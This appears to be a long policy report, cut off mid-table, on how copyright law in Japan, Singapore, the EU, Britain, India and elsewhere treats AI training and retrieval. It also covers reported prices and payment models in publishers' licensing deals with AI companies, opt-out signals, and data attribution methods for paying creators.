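Since 2019, Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act has let anyone copy a work for data analysis, or for other purposes that do not involve enjoying what the work expresses. Both companies and researchers can use the exception, and copyright owners cannot opt out. The exception does not apply when copying would unreasonably harm the owner's interests. In 2024 guidance, the Agency for Cultural Affairs gave the example of copying a database that its owner already sells for analysis. A Japanese newspaper can therefore improve its legal position by selling its archive as a dataset.

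The agency reads the exception more narrowly for retrieval, so a system that fetches articles to show users some of their wording may need permission. In August 2025 three of Japan's largest newspapers, the *Yomiuri*, the *Nikkei* and the *Asahi*, sued Perplexity over answers drawn from their articles.

Singapore's Copyright Act of 2021 permits copying for "computational data analysis", including by companies, provided they have lawful access to the work. Contracts cannot override this permission, so if a Singapore newspaper sells a developer a subscription, a clause forbidding training has no effect. The newspaper must either include a charge for training in the subscription price or refuse to sell, and a free site has no subscription price to which it could add that charge.

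### Europe's exception and its opt-out

The EU's 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, if the miner has lawful access and the owner has not opted out by reserving the right. For work published online, the reservation must be machine-readable. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* confirms that a developer needs the owner's permission if there is a valid reservation. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, also requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting copyright and opt-outs.

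Courts have had to decide which bans on automated copying a machine can read. In December 2025 an appeals court in Hamburg ruled against the photographer Robert Kneschke, whose picture LAION, a non-profit that compiles image datasets, had copied in 2021. The picture agency's terms banned automated copying in ordinary prose, and the court was not convinced that software at the time could interpret them. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's highest court, is more generous to rights holders. He accepts robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may fetch on a site, and thinks terms of use may suffice if current crawlers reliably understand them, according to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026). Under that test, a company that sells a language model would have trouble arguing that its crawler can't understand written terms.

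Owners who never opted out may still have a claim if a model has memorised their work. GEMA, which collects fees for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple requests. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the models contained copies of the lyrics and that these copies fell outside the mining exception, which permits copying for analysis but not keeping the works. The ruling was open to appeal. It helps songwriters more than newspapers, because models seldom memorise news stories, which appear on fewer sites than lyrics do.

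Wolters Kluwer's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?* concludes that the opt-out has not given creators the promised bargaining power. It attributes this to the lack of a common technical standard and to most developers operating outside the EU.

### The dolphins of Lake Balaton

The first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice is about retrieval as well as training. Like Company, a Hungarian firm that runs free, ad-funded news sites, sued Google over its Gemini chatbot. It relied on the separate right that the 2019 directive gives press publishers over online use of their publications, and did not claim copyright in the articles.

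Its example was a 2023 story about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini described a special pool 25 metres long, 15 metres wide and 5 metres deep, and reported critics' worries about the animals. None of this was in the article, as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*. (Gemini also said the pool would hold 1,000 cubic metres of water, but those dimensions give 1,875.)

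Szpunar published his *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) on 3 November. The judges don't have to follow it and have not set a date for their ruling. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises his test for chatbot answers. Publishers' rights apply if the chatbot got around a paywall or another effective barrier, or if the answer reuses the article's way of telling the story so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. Szpunar thinks the dolphin summary probably fails this test.

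Facts remain free to use, so Google would owe a newspaper nothing for an answer that gave only the two numbers from the sewage story. But Szpunar rejects Google's argument that publishers who leave their articles open have implicitly agreed to chatbots using them. That argument resembles the implied-licence defence that publishers are fighting in New York.

Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the question about training, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on these articles. The judgment may therefore leave the question open for years. That would probably suit the European Copyright Society, whose comment by Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026) urges the Court to be cautious. Szpunar's provisional view is that the mining exception generally covers training. In *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market*, a study funded by Google, Bonadio and Guadamuz (2026)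 go further and argue that training itself does not copy works. If they are right, an opt-out could affect only the downloading and storing of pages before training.

Szpunar believes his test would leave publishers in a strong bargaining position, because chatbots need the press to answer questions about the news. Thibault Schrepel, who studies competition law, disputes this in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026). He points out that Szpunar himself says blocking Google's crawlers may affect how a site appears in search. A publisher that refuses could lose readers, and the chatbot can use another publisher instead.

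Schrepel's point about search is strongest in Google's case, because a newspaper can block a developer that has no search engine without losing its place in Google's results. His point about substitutes applies to every developer, and publishers could probably overcome this problem only by acting together.

### Better pay and easier access at once

In March 2026 the European Parliament voted 460 to 71 for a resolution on copyright and generative AI, according to *Comments to European Commission Regarding the Copyright Environment in Europe* (2026) by ITIF, an American technology think tank that opposes broad mandatory licensing for training. Parliament considered existing EU law insufficient. In May the Commission asked for evidence on possible changes, with a deadline of 25 June (European Commission, 2026). A proposal could follow in early 2027, according to MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing,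 remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026).

Agence Europe's *European Commission explores targeted changes to EU rules* reports that the Commission wants to improve creators' pay while giving developers easier access to protected work. These aims are compatible where the cost of making a deal is what prevents it. Suppose an archive is worth 20,000 euros to a developer and the publisher would accept 12,000, but lawyers and negotiation would cost the developer 10,000, so no deal happens. If a standard contract cuts that cost to 2,000, the developer can pay the publisher 15,000, and each side comes out 3,000 ahead.

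The aims do conflict where developers now train on work for free because its owner has not opted out. Any payment for that work would be a new cost to the developer, so the Commission will have to choose between the two sides in those cases, even if contracts improve.

The Wolters Kluwer article also criticises the Commission for treating training and retrieval as one problem. It argues that price mediation can work for retrieval, where a system can record which article it used, but that any payment for training would need to work more like a levy.

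### Permission in Britain and Australia

British law has a copyright exception for text and data mining, but only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed extending it to companies, with an opt-out like Europe's. Of the people who answered its online survey, 3 per cent supported that plan and 88 per cent wanted developers to need a licence in every case. The respondents chose to take part, so they are not a representative sample of the public, but few creators had asked for the plan.

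In March 2026, the House of Lords' Communications and Digital Committee urged UK ministers to rule out a commercial exception with an opt-out and to build a licensing market instead. Later that month, the government said in its report on copyright and AI that it no longer had a preferred option and would not change the law until it was confident that a reform would work. The rule requiring permission remains, mostly because the government withdrew its alternative.

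In October 2025, Australia's attorney-general, Michelle Rowland, ruled out a copyright exception for text and data mining. She asked an advisory group to consider voluntary or compulsory collective licensing and a cheaper way to bring small copyright claims.

### Compulsory payment in India and Brazil

A committee set up by India's Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade proposed a mandatory licence in December 2025. Developers could train on any work they had lawfully accessed, and owners could not refuse. Once developers sold a product, they would pay a share of their revenue to one central body, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, dissented and asked for a copyright exception for training, with an opt-out for owners. The proposal was for consultation and did not change the law.

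Brazil's Senate passed an AI bill in December 2024 that would require developers to disclose the protected works they used and would let owners forbid the use or be paid for it. The bill then went to the Chamber of Deputies, where technology companies and artists have both lobbied over the copyright chapter.

An EU country acting alone might have difficulty copying India. On 19 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar of the Court of Justice of the European Union gave his opinion on a Belgian law about payment for online use of news, music and films, which Google, Spotify and others are challenging. The Court's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports his view that a state may organise negotiations, but that publishers must remain able to refuse use of their work or allow it for free. He also thinks a state may give authors and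 performers a right to payment that they cannot sign over to a producer, though he objects to some of Belgium's detailed rules. The case is not about AI. If the judges agree with him, a country could probably guarantee journalists a share of licence income more easily than it could force newspapers to license.

### Copies on other people's sites

A robots.txt file covers only one site, but copies of a work may appear on many. A photographer can block crawlers from her own portfolio but not from the magazines, fan pages and advertisers that use her pictures. In a position paper for a workshop on internet standards, OpenAI called robots.txt an incomplete solution because many creators don't control the sites where their work appears.

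*AI preferences and opt-out signals*, from the news industry's technical standards body IPTC, reports that 41.3 per cent of the sites surveyed block Common Crawl's crawler. A photograph can enter Common Crawl's archive through any site that doesn't block the crawler. If a photograph is on five of the surveyed sites and each decides independently, the chance that all five block the crawler is about 1 in 80.

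Blocking also doesn't remove the copies that Common Crawl already has. In June 2026 the trade body Digital Content Next demanded that Common Crawl stop scraping its members' content and remove their protected material from its datasets (Southern, 2026, *US Publishers Demand Common Crawl Stop Scraping Their Content*).

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI now support a simpler signal, which lets a site refuse AI training with one entry in robots.txt. Previously, a site had to name each company's crawler. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic submitted the proposal, *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, on 30 October 2026. The task force had already been working on AI preferences for nearly two years, as Cooper (2026) explains in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means*, and its own working group has a separate draft,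 *AI Preference Attachment* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026).

Companies will treat the entry differently. Google plans to treat it as a refusal of Google-Extended, which also removes a site from the pages the Gemini app uses for its answers, according to *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* (Sasson, 2026). A newspaper that objects to training will therefore also be excluded from Gemini's answers unless Google separates the two. From February 2027, Microsoft will offer a separate setting for retrieval. The entry does not stop a crawler from fetching a page, and a site without it states no preference.

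The four companies have not promised to avoid buying data from other scrapers or using Common Crawl. For that reason, Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for independent sites, called the signal "window dressing" in Abu-Fadel's *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary* (2026). Meta has not committed to the signal.

The same article reports that the four companies' crawlers made roughly 1 billion requests to some 50 publishers' properties in a month, and that only 0.15 per cent of these were for robots.txt. That is still about 1,000 readings per property per day, and a crawler needs to check the file only occasionally, so the low share does not show that the crawlers ignore it. Nor does it measure whether they obeyed the file after reading it. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports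 that OpenAI no longer applies robots.txt to pages that ChatGPT fetches because a user asked.

An opt-out attached to the work would solve more of the problem than one attached to the site. The Commission has been studying a registry that would store a digital fingerprint of each reserved work, so that developers could recognise copies wherever they found them. This could suit photographs and recordings, which people usually copy whole. It would help less with news, because a rewritten story has a different fingerprint and may not infringe copyright anyway.

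### Models trained in another country

Copyright law generally applies where the copying happens. Getty Images, the picture agency, sued Stability AI in London over the image model Stable Diffusion, but dropped its main claim, about training, because it could not show that any training took place in Britain. It argued instead that offering the model in Britain amounted to importing an infringing copy. The High Court rejected this argument in November 2025 because the model does not store the pictures. Getty won only a narrow point about trademarks and later got permission to appeal.

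Britain therefore has one of the stricter training rules on paper, but a developer can avoid it by using a data centre abroad. The Munich and London courts also differ on whether a model can contain copies. This may be partly because of the evidence, since GEMA could get whole verses out of ChatGPT.

The AI Act tries to close the gap in Europe. A recital, an explanatory passage at the start of a law, implies that anyone selling a general-purpose model in the EU must follow EU copyright rules wherever the training happened. In MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict over territoriality* (2025), the copyright scholar João Pedro Quintais objects that this causes more confusion than clarity, because training abroad falls under the law of the country where it happens. The Act's binding text does require every such developer to have a copyright policy, and the EU's AI Office can enforce this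 requirement. Newspapers gain little directly, since they would not receive any fines.

Retrieval is easier to regulate across borders because the answer reaches a reader in the regulating country. Szpunar concludes that the press publishers' right can apply to Gemini's answers without applying EU law outside the EU. India's committee and Open Future propose charges on revenue, which would also make it unnecessary to establish where the training took place.

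### Lists of what developers used

An owner who doesn't know that a developer used a work can neither sue nor check whether an opt-out worked. The AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template requires the summary to list the largest public datasets and the top 10 per cent of web domains scraped, though smaller companies need only list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A developer that scraped 2 million domains would name 200,000 and could easily leave out a small local newspaper. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell owners on request whether they scraped a particular domain.

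Since January 2026, California has required developers to publish a general description of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material. A bill in the state legislature, AB 412, would also make developers document the registered works they trained on and answer owners who ask about their own. The Assembly passed it in 2025, and its sponsor then held it over to 2026.

Opponents object that developers have no usable list of protected works to check against. American copyright begins when someone writes or records a work, even if it is never registered. The U.S. Copyright Office's public catalogue covers only registered works and mostly gives titles, names and dates. A photographer can register up to 750 published pictures in one application, and nobody could match a catalogue entry for "Spring 2019 photographs" to a file in a training set.

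This is a good objection to making developers identify every protected work themselves. It is weaker against a duty to answer requests, because the owner can supply the picture or text and the developer only has to search for it. OpenAI's search of ChatGPT conversations for passages from the novelists' books shows that large-scale text matching is possible, although training sets are far bigger and cropped or rewritten copies are harder to find.

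Disclosure is also much less useful where developers may train on copyrighted work without permission or payment. A Japanese novelist who learned that a developer had used all her books would usually have no grounds to sue. A British novelist might be able to sue, but only if the disclosure also included where the training took place.

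## What AI companies pay for content, and on what terms

AI companies already buy content from hundreds of publishers and websites, including in countries where courts have not decided whether they have to. They rarely reveal what they pay. *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) covers 73 publicly known data deals and reports a price for only 16. Those 16 add up to $677.3 million, which isn't an annual figure because the contracts differ in length. News Corp's contract with OpenAI, reported at about $250 million, makes up more than a third of the total.

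### Who sells and who buys

News publishers were the sellers in 26 of the 73 deals and image libraries in 16. Fifteen deals covered academic work, and 14 covered posts by users of sites such as Reddit. OpenAI was the buyer in 24 deals, Google in 6 and Perplexity in 3.

Other lists give different totals because they count different things. Rob Kelly, who once ran a magazine publisher's licensing business, has logged 99 deals, according to The Media Copilot. Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a public relations agency's tracker, listed more than 40 by 26 November 2026. The Copyright Alliance's *AI Licensing* (2025) also lists collective schemes, which are licences on offer and not necessarily sold. The group says its list illustrates a robust and expanding market, which copyright owners want to prove in court.

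New buyers have appeared since late 2025. Meta signed deals with CNN, Fox News, People Inc. and others in December 2025. In June 2026 Snowflake, which sells data software to businesses, signed 17 publishers so that its customers' AI agents can consult their articles. Google's News AI pilot has grown from a handful of newspapers to 400 publications, according to the company's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). In November Anthropic reportedly signed its first news publisher, the Associated Press, after years of relying on fair use while its rivals paid (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*).

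### Reported prices

Most known prices come from journalists' unnamed sources. Reddit is an exception, since it told investors before listing its shares in 2024 that it had signed data contracts worth $203 million in total, lasting two to three years. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, and Everything-PR have collected the main reported figures for single deals:

| Seller and buyer | Reported price | Length | Status |
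|---|---|---|---|
| News Corp and OpenAI | More than $250 million in total | Five years | Press reports |
| Reddit and Google | About $60 million a year | Not reported | Press reports |
| News Corp and Meta | Up to $50 million a year | At least three years | Reported by News Corp's own *Wall Street Journal* |
| *New York Times* and Amazon | $20 to 25 million a year | Several years | Press reports |
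| Axel Springer and OpenAI | About $13 million a year | Three years | Press reports |
| *Financial Times* and OpenAI | $5 to 10 million a year | Several years | Press reports |
| *Times of India*'s publisher and OpenAI | About $5 million a year | Not reported | One trade outlet, unconfirmed |
| Indian Express Group and OpenAI | About $3 million a year | Not reported | One trade outlet, unconfirmed |

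These are the largest deals. In 2024 OpenAI was reportedly offering news organisations $1 million to $5 million a year, and the magazine publisher Future called its OpenAI deal "not financially material". Even Amazon's payment to the *New York Times* is only about 1 per cent of the publisher's revenue. Kelly points out that the fees are better compared with profit than with revenue, because the articles already exist and almost all of the fee is profit. He estimates that OpenAI's payment of roughly $50 million a year could exceed what most of News Corp's publications earn.

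The reported value of a deal can also include more than cash. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's deal with the newspaper's owner included credits for using OpenAI's technology. Suppose a publisher signs a $2 million deal, half of it in credits, and would otherwise have spent $300,000 on that software. The credits are worth between $300,000 and $1 million to the publisher, and probably cost OpenAI less than $1 million to provide.

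Village Media, a Canadian local news company, received funding, credits and technical support from OpenAI, with no cash figure reported. Some small publishers may get little beyond that kind of support. Axios got money to open four local newsrooms, in Pittsburgh, Kansas City, Boulder and Huntsville. Few other known deal terms pay directly for new reporting.

Contracts often promise links as well, but these have lost value. In Brookings' *Same gatekeepers, new tollbooths in the AI content licensing market* (2026), Courtney Radsch of the Open Markets Institute, an American anti-monopoly group, reports that publishers with deals at first received clicks from AI products at a much higher rate than publishers without them. By the end of 2025 that advantage had almost vanished, as click-through rates from AI systems fell about sixfold.

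### From archives to answers

By Kelly's count, the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training. Training is now the main emphasis in 40 to 50 per cent of deals. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because a contract can include training without emphasising it, but recent deals show a shift away from training. *Le Monde*'s 2025 agreement with Perplexity covers answers with links and excludes training. The *Washington Post*'s agreement with OpenAI lets ChatGPT show summaries, quotations and links.

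Pachal (2026), in *Publishers finally have AI buyers but no say in the price*, thinks the lawsuits have held back the market for training data because nobody wants to build a system to pay for something that a court may soon declare free. Another reason is that a developer that has trained on a newspaper's archive has less need to go back to it, but still needs new stories to answer questions about current news.

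The Associated Press deal is a good example of what buyers want now. It reportedly let Claude show the agency's election results, with credit, on the night of the American midterms. Copyright doesn't protect vote counts, so it explains little of the price. Anthropic was apparently paying for reliable numbers within minutes from an organisation that collects them across the country. According to a Google policy paper quoted in Press Gazette, deals for specialised, non-public content are the most likely to last.

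Radsch objects to treating retrieval as a separate market, because a model must be trained before it can write an answer from a fetched article. She argues that a publisher charging only for retrieval gives away its contribution to that training. She is right that the answer depends on both training and retrieval, but a developer can train a model without any one newspaper's archive. Her argument is stronger if publishers bargain as a group, and as a warning to read a contract closely before giving up claims over past training.

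### What each kind of payment measures

With a flat fee, no one has to track how often an AI company uses a publisher's stories. The publisher can budget for the money, but it earns nothing extra if ChatGPT uses its stories ten times as often as expected. Jia and colleagues found no sign in the public record that payments under the large news contracts rise with use.

When AI companies pay per use, payments rise with demand. In March 2026 Reach, which publishes the *Mirror* and the *Express*, agreed that Amazon would pay according to how much its Nova model and Alexa assistant used Reach's work. Reach's chief executive told staff that this gave the company more control and visibility than a flat fee for universal access. But Reach cannot observe Alexa's answers in people's homes, so it has to trust Amazon's count or negotiate a right to audit it.

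Under pay-per-crawl, the publisher's side counts the pages that AI crawlers take. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects a large share of the world's websites, moved to block AI crawlers by default in mid-2025 and launched a payment system at the same time. The publisher sets a price per page. When a crawler requests a page, Cloudflare replies that payment is required and states the price. If the crawler's owner agrees, the crawler repeats the request and accepts the price. Cloudflare then delivers the page, bills the owner and passes the money on to the publisher.

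A publisher and an AI company can agree on how many pages a crawler fetched, but that number may have little to do with how much the company gained. For the nursing-home investigation, the newspaper needed 0.4 cents from each of 3 million answers to replace $12,000 of lost advertising. At 1 cent per crawl, it would earn $30,000 if the company fetched the page again for every answer, but only 1 cent if the company fetched it once and kept a copy. A publisher that charges per crawl therefore also needs a rule against storing pages, but it can't see whether the company follows it.

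A revenue share ties payment more closely to the value of the content but requires more trust from publishers. ProRata, a start-up that runs the AI search engine Gist, offers publishers half of the revenue from its answers and uses its own software to estimate how much each source contributed. If an answer earns 2 cents and the software credits a newspaper with 30 per cent of it, the newspaper gets 0.3 cents. More than 500 publications had joined by June 2025. As far as Kelly knows, they have not been paid yet.

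Perplexity first offered publishers a share of its advertising income and later set up a $42.5 million pool for them. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Perplexity divides the pool by how often people visit a publisher's pages in its Comet browser, how often the pages appear in the browser's AI search results, and how often its AI agent uses them for tasks. Because the pool is fixed, each publisher's payment also depends on how much other publishers' pages are used. If 500 publishers had equal use, each would get $85,000. If another 500 joined with the same use, each would get $42,500.

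Google's "AI contribution pilot", which is separate from its News AI programme, pays a site when Google judges that its content "significantly" helps to produce an answer in Gemini or Google's AI search features. Davies and Guaglione (2026) report in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers* that participants see a monthly sum in Google's dashboard for website owners, but no explanation of how Google calculated it. The Information puts the number of publishers in the pilot at about 100 (*Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*).

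Several small and midsize participants in Google's test of AI payments to publishers said the payments came to about 0.1 per cent of their advertising revenue (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely*). For a site with $2 million a year in advertising revenue, that is $2,000 a year. If half of the site's visits come from Google, and AI Overviews cut those by the 15 per cent that Agarwal and Sen's experiment found, the site loses about $150,000 a year. One publisher is on course to receive more than $1 million a year and another has received $50,000 to $60,000, while some smaller sites have received less than $1,000 over several months.

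| Form of payment | What is counted | Who counts | What the publisher can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Nothing after signing | Nobody | That the money arrived |
| Fee per use | Answers that use the work | The AI company | The company's reports, or its records if the contract allows an audit |
| Revenue share | Income from answers, and each source's part in them | The AI company | The same |
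| Google's pilot | Google's estimate of a page's contribution | Google | A monthly total |
| Pay-per-crawl | Pages fetched | Cloudflare or a similar firm | Its own records of visits by crawlers |

Publishers have to rely on the AI company for good measures of their content's value, because the ones they can track themselves are poor. Audits would help, but buyers agree to them only with fairly large publishers.

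### Marketplaces and shared licences

Marketplaces cut the cost of making a deal. In Microsoft's Publisher Content Marketplace, publishers list their work and AI companies pay for what their products use. Microsoft was the first buyer, for its Copilot assistant, and the launch partners included the Associated Press, USA Today Co. and People Inc. A local newspaper could in principle sell there without hiring a lawyer for each customer.

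The Open Markets Institute sees this arrangement as a trap for publishers. Its *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating* summarises a study of the licensing market by Radsch and Karina Montoya, based on more than 35 interviews and consultations. They found that publishers turn to licensing because AI products have taken visits from their sites, and then have to license their work through companies that make those products. Microsoft, for example, runs the marketplace, buys from it and is a defendant in the *New York Times* case. The interviews were with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups, so the study is better evidence of sellers' views than of buyers'.

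Publishers could come to depend on Microsoft, which could then change the terms. The study does not show that Microsoft has abused its position, and a marketplace needs a large buyer to attract sellers. Independent marketplaces offer an alternative, but most rely on venture capital, and a large technology company could buy them. The Open Markets Institute's *Joint White Paper Plots Sustainable Path for AI* proposes limiting infrastructure companies' control over prices or access.

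Trade bodies also offer voluntary collective licences. In March 2026 the News/Media Alliance, which has about 2,200 members, agreed terms with Bria, a maker of AI systems for businesses. Each member decides whether to join, and Bria gives participating publishers half the revenue, divided according to how often its customers use their work. This saves both sides the cost of separate negotiations. But the deal gives publishers less bargaining power than the intermediary that Dai and colleagues propose would, because Bria is a small buyer and members who stay out can still sell their work elsewhere.

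Really Simple Licensing (RSL) is a standard for stating licence terms in a form software can read. A site adds a line to its robots.txt file pointing to a licence, which might allow search indexing for free, charge for each crawl or each answer, and forbid training. An associated collective offers to negotiate and collect payments for many sites at once. Digiday mentions protocols from the IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising. None of these standards measures use, and they keep crawlers out only if a company such as Cloudflare enforces the terms.

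### What gives a publisher leverage

Publishers have few large customers. OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Perplexity made more than 40 per cent of the purchases that Jia and colleagues counted. One person told the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre in Oxford, that the buyers are "a handful of players with endless resources". Another said that OpenAI seemed to sign one publisher per country, usually the largest. OpenAI has since followed that pattern less strictly. It signed two Indian groups in September 2026 and two French ones in November, adding to its existing deal with *Le Monde*. New buyers help publishers mainly by adding fees. News Corp, for example, now sells to OpenAI, Meta and Apple.

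Large publishers can also sue. News Corp, the *New York Times*, USA Today Co., CNN and Reddit license their work to some AI companies while suing others. Robert Thomson, News Corp's chief executive, said in November 2026 that the company would try to get AI firms to pay and would otherwise sue them. The Brazilian newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo* sued OpenAI in August 2025 and signed a commercial agreement with it the following May, the first reported case of a lawsuit ending in such a deal.

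Blocking crawlers is a cheaper way to put pressure on AI companies. In May 2026 Dow Jones changed the robots.txt files of the *Wall Street Journal* and its sister sites to refuse all but about 60 approved bots, to get AI companies to negotiate. According to *被网站“断粮”，Anthropic首次掏钱买新闻内容授权*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026), some publishers had blocked Anthropic for the same reason, and Claude struggled with questions about current events as a result. Blocking plausibly helped bring about the Associated Press deal, although an approaching election would have been reason enough.

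Sites that used this tactic against Google previously lost their place in ordinary search results, as Computer Weekly explains. Google began rolling out its separate opt-out for AI Overviews worldwide on 31 August, according to *Google Search Console AI performance reports and Search generative AI control* (Schwartz, 2026). In Britain, the CMA's *Publisher conduct requirement* (2026) also forbids Google to lower a site's search ranking for opting out, and gives Google until early March 2027 to offer a control for individual pages.

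The value of this right depends on whether Google can find the same information elsewhere. Suppose Overviews based on a regional newspaper's stories cost the paper $30,000 a year in lost visits and are worth $50,000 to Google. When opting out also meant losing $400,000 of search visits, Google could pay nothing. Now, if no other site has the stories, the paper can recover its $30,000 by opting out, so a deal should be worth between $30,000 and $50,000. If other sites have rewritten the stories, opting out might recover only $5,000 and cost Google $8,000, so the price would fall between those two amounts.

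Page-level control may be the most useful part of Google's AI opt-out, because a newspaper could withhold an exclusive investigation for its first few days and leave its routine pages in. MediaPost's *Google Gives Publishers Opt-Out For AI* calls the decision whether to opt out difficult for publishers, since AI Overviews has more than 2.5 billion monthly users. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use* that the European Commission has asked publishers whether the control is enough.

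Pachal describes a similar view of prices from the media analyst Brian Morrissey, who thinks most content isn't unique enough to sell. An AI system needs only one good enchilada recipe, for example. Google's payments fit this view, since participants say that subjects with keen audiences and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, earn more. If prices depend on uniqueness, an investigation that other sites rewrite within hours could earn little.

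### Companies that resell what they scrape

AI companies can also buy news without dealing with a newspaper. Pachal describes firms such as Exa, Parallel and Tavily that collect web pages on a large scale and sell the results to AI developers, advertising agencies, investment firms and even other publishers. One estimate puts this business at about $1 billion, more than all the disclosed prices in Jia and colleagues' list combined. The estimate suggests that buyers will pay for current information, and that much of the money goes to the firms that deliver it.

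A company that resells news articles has no reporters to pay, so it can undercut the newspaper that published them. In November 2026 the *New York Times* and three other newspapers sued Brave, which makes a web browser and a search engine, alleging that it scrapes news and sells it to AI companies including Anthropic, Perplexity and Mistral. News Corp had sued Brave in July. If courts hold resellers liable, publishers will find it easier to defend their own prices. Otherwise, a developer can obey every publisher's robots.txt and still get the articles from a reseller.

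Blocking is also getting less reliable. The rate at which AI bots bypass voluntary restrictions rose from 3.3 to 12.9 per cent in six months, according to the Open Markets Institute. Most bots still comply, but one reseller that doesn't can supply the same article to all its customers.

### What a price shows

A contract's price covers everything the buyer gets, which may include a fast feed, permission to display text, a promise not to sue and favourable publicity. Working out the price of training rights alone would require two contracts that differed only in whether they allowed training, and no such pair is public. *Le Monde*'s deal with Perplexity excludes training but has no reported price. Amazon's deal with the *New York Times* has a reported price but covers training, summaries and excerpts together. The roughly $3,100 a book that Anthropic agreed to pay in the *Bartz* settlement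 was compensation for piracy.

Some payments may mostly buy goodwill. From 2020 Google paid publishers at least $1 billion through News Showcase, officially for displaying their work in Google News, though many in the industry saw it as lobbying. Google described its first AI deals with newspapers as a commercial partnership rather than as licences, although MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026) says the company has acknowledged paying for the delivery and use of news to develop AI features. The wording may matter in court, where a market for licences counts against a developer.

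For these reasons, reported prices may overstate the value of the journalism. But a developer that expects to win in court offers less for a license, and it is hard to know which effect is larger.

The Open Markets Institute wants the law to require disclosure of deal terms, along with statutory licences and group bargaining. A publisher that was offered $40,000 could then find out that a similar rival got $400,000. Buyers might offer less as a result, since a high price for one seller would encourage every other seller to ask for the same. Publishers would probably still gain, because a buyer now knows what dozens of sellers accepted, while each seller usually knows only its own price.

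### Small publishers and independent creators

Radsch and Montoya divide the market into a few large direct deals, a layer of marketplaces, and a majority that gets nothing, including local newspapers, regional broadcasters, outlets that don't publish in English, and individual journalists and artists. Kelly thinks medium-sized publishers have a particular problem because they lack the lawyers that large publishers have and, unlike many small ones, can't be satisfied with just being discovered.

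Small publishers have slightly more access to the market than they did in 2024. They can join Google's pilot or the Bria licence, or set a price for crawlers. In June 2026, more than 30 American local publishers with about 400 titles jointly sued OpenAI and Microsoft. But making it easier to sell content does not raise its price. A marketplace may let a local newspaper sell its stories to a developer, but if they are worth $5,000 a year, the sale won't cover a reporter's salary.

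Independent creators have even less to bargain with. A photographer with her own website can block crawlers or publish RSL terms in an afternoon, but no AI company will notice that her pictures are missing. Her work is more likely to enter the market through a company that hosts it, such as Shutterstock, which signs the contract and collects the fee.

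## Can the money reach the people who made the work?

When an AI company pays Shutterstock for pictures, Shutterstock has to decide how much of the fee each photographer gets. It could pay according to how much each person's pictures contributed to the model, if anyone could measure that. Photographers also need a contract or a law that entitles them to a share, and many people whose work trains AI have neither.

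### Measuring what one person contributed

Data attribution means estimating how much each training work contributed to a model or to one of its outputs. In the most direct test, a developer trains a model on the full dataset and uses it to make a picture. The developer then trains a second model on the same data minus one photographer's work, and gives it the same prompt and random starting point. If the second picture looks the same, her work was not necessary to make it.

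A developer with 100,000 contributors would have to train its model 100,000 more times, so researchers look for shortcuts. *GUDA* describes briefly training the finished model further so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a particular group of pictures. Influence functions calculate how the output would change if one work counted slightly less in training. The method that needs the least computation finds the training pictures that most resemble the output, but a resemblance does not prove that the model learned anything from them.

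Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026) write in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* that current attribution methods are too unreliable for practical use. The admission is fairly credible because they work for Sony, which owns one of the largest record companies and would gain from a method that worked. But they were also introducing their own method, which gave them a reason to criticise the others.

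### Dividing the value of near copies

Even a perfect measurement would not settle how to credit works that overlap. Suppose an AI company uses three sources, A, B and C. A and B are each worth 6 to the company on their own, but they are near copies, so together they are worth only 7. C is worth 3, whether alone or added to the others, so A with C is worth 9, B with C is worth 9, and all three are worth 10.

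The company could pay each source the amount the company would lose without it. Without A the company would still have 9 of its 10, so A would get 1, and so would B. Without C it would have 7, so C would get 3. The company would pay out 5 and keep the other 5, although it would have earned nothing with none of the sources.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, divides the whole 10. It imagines the sources arriving one at a time, credits each with what it adds on arrival, and averages the result over every possible order:

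| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 1 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 1 | 6 | 3 |
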